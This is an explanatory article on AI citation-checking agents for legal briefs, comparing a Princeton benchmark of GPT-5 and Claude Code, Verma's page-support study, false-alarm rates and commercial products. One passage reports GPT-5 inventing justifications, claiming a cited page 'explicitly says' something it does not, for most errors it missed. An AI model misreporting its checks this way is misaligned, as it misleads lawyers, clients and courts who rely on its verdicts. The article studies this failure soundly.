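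The full set has 1,300 short texts. The researchers took 1,000 excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and planted errors in half of them. The other 300 are statements by older models about what a case had decided. The researchers checked these by hand and found 42 correct. They used 390 of the 1,300 texts for the final test.

### How the search agent works

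The checker is an agent, meaning a language model that runs searches and uses the results to choose its next action. It starts by listing the excerpt's citations, quotations and legal claims. It is then instructed to choose the action likely to remove the most uncertainty, usually looking up a citation in CourtListener.

If CourtListener has the case, the agent downloads the decision and searches it for the quoted words. If the text includes the printed page numbers, the agent can also check whether the words appear on the cited page. To check a legal claim, it reads the relevant part of the decision. If CourtListener has no match, the agent searches the web. After every action, it updates its list, marking each item as correct, false or pending. It stops when it has finished or after 30 steps, and returns the passages it classifies as false.

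For example, one brief cited *Walters v. Benedict College*, an unpublished 2006 decision, by its Westlaw number. A CourtListener search for that number returned nothing, but a web search found a federal court document that cited the same decision, and the agent correctly accepted the case as real. Such a citation is reasonable evidence that a case exists, but weak evidence of what the court decided. An invented case can also appear on the web once a filed brief cites it.

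The agent, using GPT-5, took an average of 15.3 steps per excerpt. The excerpts are short, with a median of two citations. At that rate, a brief with 60 citations would need roughly 265 steps, and the longest brief the researchers collected has more than 1,000 citations.

### How many errors it found, and how many false alarms

The researchers also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on the model Opus 4.8. It used its own method and had access to CourtListener and the web.

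| | GPT-5 in the Princeton agent | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, all errors | 84.4% | 62.8% |
| Invented cases | 100% | 93.5% |
| Mismatched names | 100% | 83.8% |
| Wrong pages | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| Misquotes | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Misrepresentations | 83.2% | 66.4% |
| Precision | 40.8% | 76.1% |
| F1 score | 55.0% | 68.8% |

GPT-5 did much worse without search, finding only 58.2% of the errors. The perfect score on invented cases is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers' invented citations named court reporters (series of published decisions) that do not exist. A citation that a model invents usually names a real reporter and a plausible volume, so it may be harder to catch.

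The F1 score combines precision (P) and recall (R) in one number:

F1 = 2 × P × R ÷ (P + R)

The paper's abstract gives GPT-5's recall and F1 score but not its precision. One can work it out by rearranging the formula:

P = F1 × R ÷ (2 × R − F1) = 0.550 × 0.844 ÷ (1.688 − 0.550) = 40.8%

This matches the precision in the paper's results. A buyer can calculate precision the same way when a vendor advertises only recall and F1, as long as both come from the same counts.

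A precision of 40.8% means that about six in ten flags are false alarms. The recall figures imply that the test contained 314 errors. GPT-5 found 265 of them, but a reviewer would have had to check about 650 flags to confirm them, including about 385 false alarms. Claude Code found about 197 errors with only about 260 flags.

GPT-5 found 68 more errors than Claude Code but produced about 390 more flags. At five minutes per flag, the reviewer would spend nearly half an hour for each additional error found. A law firm might accept that for a brief on which a client's case depends, but prefer Claude Code's shorter list for an internal memo. However, Claude Code missed nearly all the wrong page numbers and a third of the misrepresentations, so someone would still have to read the cited decisions.

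Some of the apparent false alarms were real mistakes. The agent found more than ten errors that lawyers had made in the original briefs, such as citing "216 F.3d 659" instead of "276 F.3d 659". The researchers added these errors to their answer key.

### Are misquotes hard to find?

Liu and colleagues write that all the models struggle most with wrong pages, misquotes and misrepresentations. This seems to contradict GPT-5's 95.2% recall on misquotes (40 out of 42).

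False alarms could explain the difference if GPT-5 found the misquotes by flagging every small discrepancy. An exact text search would find no match for the planted misquotes, which replaced only one or two words, but it would also find no match for quotations with harmless differences, such as "fact checking" in place of "factchecking". The researchers set aside 22 passages in the original briefs as too uncertain to count as errors or as correct, and 15 of those concerned quotations. That hints at a problem with false alarms, but the agents did not label their flags by type, so nobody can calculate precision for misquotes alone.

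Two simpler explanations are more likely. Weaker models did struggle, with Qwen3-8B finding only 31% of the misquotes. The sentence also appears in Liu and colleagues' May 2026 draft, where GPT-5's recall on misquotes was 82.6%, and they probably kept it when they updated the number.

### Missing cases and missing page numbers

US court decisions are in the public domain, but no free service has all of them. CourtListener had no match for about 10% of the citations in the briefs the researchers collected, mostly ones that used Westlaw or Lexis numbers. Commercial databases have better coverage, but a single search can cost up to $100, which people without a lawyer are the least likely to be able to afford.

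Citation-checking software can mistake a real case for an invented one when the case is missing from the database it searches. The test included 132 correct citations that CourtListener could not match. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of them as false, GPT-5 flagged 25% and Claude Code 11%. For GPT-5, these were 33 of about 385 false alarms. A complete database would therefore help, but most of the false alarms seem to have other causes.

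Canada has a free national database, CanLII, and one Canadian tribunal noted that "a simple search on CanLII" is enough to check whether a case exists. But CanLII does not allow automated agents, so a person has to do the search.

Page numbers are a separate problem because they often come from commercial publishers. About a fifth of the decisions the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. In the May draft, GPT-5 found only 18.2% of the wrong pages, which the researchers' blog post attributes to missing information rather than the model's ability. The later version of the agent checks page markers where they are available, which probably explains much of the rise to 52.8%.

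A second study suggests that the models' ability also matters. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, gave 14 model configurations the text of the cited page, so they had nothing to look up and only had to judge whether the page supported the claim. They detected at least 93% of the errors in which Verma had replaced the whole case with an unrelated one. When only the page number had been changed, they detected 37% to 61% of the errors in court opinions and 52% to 83% in lawyers' briefs. Legal analysts who checked a sample agreed with Verma's labels only 84% to 88% of the time, so some of the altered pages may have supported the claim by chance, but the models still missed many real errors.

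In one example, a brief quotes a court as writing that "statements must be analyzed in context". The altered citation leads to a page about competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted it and claimed that the page "explicitly says" something similar, which it does not. GPT-5 invented a justification of this kind for about two thirds of the errors it missed. When a missed citation included a quotation, the quoted words were absent from the page 92% of the time, which an ordinary text search would have found.

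Verma also tried stricter instructions, which told the models to confirm that the quoted words were on the page and not to accept a page just because it was on the right subject. With these instructions, the models found more errors but also raised more false alarms. The table applies GPT-5's rates on briefs to a hypothetical brief with 60 citations, three of which give the wrong page.

| Instructions to GPT-5 | Errors found, of 3 | False alarms, of 57 correct citations |
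|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.3 | 8.2 |
| Stricter | 2.7 | 12.8 |

Even with the standard instructions, nearly four in five flags would be false alarms. Precision is lower here than in the Princeton test largely because only 5% of the citations are wrong, compared with about a quarter in that test. A firm whose drafts are fairly accurate can expect most of a checker's flags to be mistaken.

### Whether a checker makes people check less

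Neither study tested how reviewers behave when they have a checker. Verma warns that missed errors create "false reassurance", which seems likely. A person who assumes a colleague has already checked a brief may open fewer of the sources, and might trust software more than a colleague.

The output format could make this worse, because the Princeton agent returns only the passages it considers false. A citation it has confirmed therefore looks the same as one it never reached. GPT-5 ran out of steps on 29.5% of the excerpts, which caused about 37% of its missed errors. A checker for everyday use should list unfinished checks separately so the reviewer knows where to start.

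A written verdict can also mislead. A lawyer who reads that a page "expressly states" the claim has little reason to open it. Showing the page next to the claim would be safer, because the lawyer could see the text about casinos. Frequent false alarms are also a risk, because a reviewer who has dismissed eight mistaken flags in a row may dismiss the ninth without looking.

The results support dividing the work between software and a person. Software can look up every case and search for every quotation. A person should still read the cases that matter most to the argument, whether or not the software has flagged them. If the software replaces that reading, the errors it misses will reach the court or the client.

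### Commercial checkers

Vendors already offer products that do some of this. Black names seven, including one that costs $19.99 per document and two that are free, but gives no accuracy figures. Nobody appears to have published an independent test of these products, so the Princeton results are the closest guide to how accurate they might be.

The products check citations against different databases. LawDroid's CiteCheck AI uses public sources such as CourtListener, so it may have the same gaps as the Princeton agent. Clearbrief uses databases from LexisNexis, Fastcase and vLex, according to LawNext's *Clearbrief launches cite check report* (2025). Clearbrief also scores how well the cited source supports each sentence and flags low scores. The user has to upload any case that is available only on Westlaw.

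Thomson Reuters (2026) describes a function called Verify, launched in February, that shows each statement in a research report next to the passages it relies on. This is close to the safer design described above. A second tool checks an entire brief for misrepresentations of law. The company also says its software confirms that the AI has "actually read and reviewed" each source. This is less reassuring, since the models in Verma's test were given the right page and still misjudged it.

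Some companies are also trying to automate the check that the Princeton test leaves out, which is whether a case is still good law. Legal Tech Monitor's *Filevine takes on Shepards and KeyCite* (2026) reports that Filevine, a legal software company, has built a rival to those two established services. Filevine says its product assesses the passage a lawyer wants to rely on, while the older services apply their warnings to whole opinions. That could be useful when a later court has rejected only part of a decision, but the claim comes from the vendor.

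LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026) argues that the Stanford results from 2024 are too old to use against today's legal products. That is fair for the percentages, but it does not show that the new checkers work. Before buying one, a firm can plant errors of all five types in an old brief, add an overruled case, and count both the errors the product finds and the correct citations it wrongly flags.
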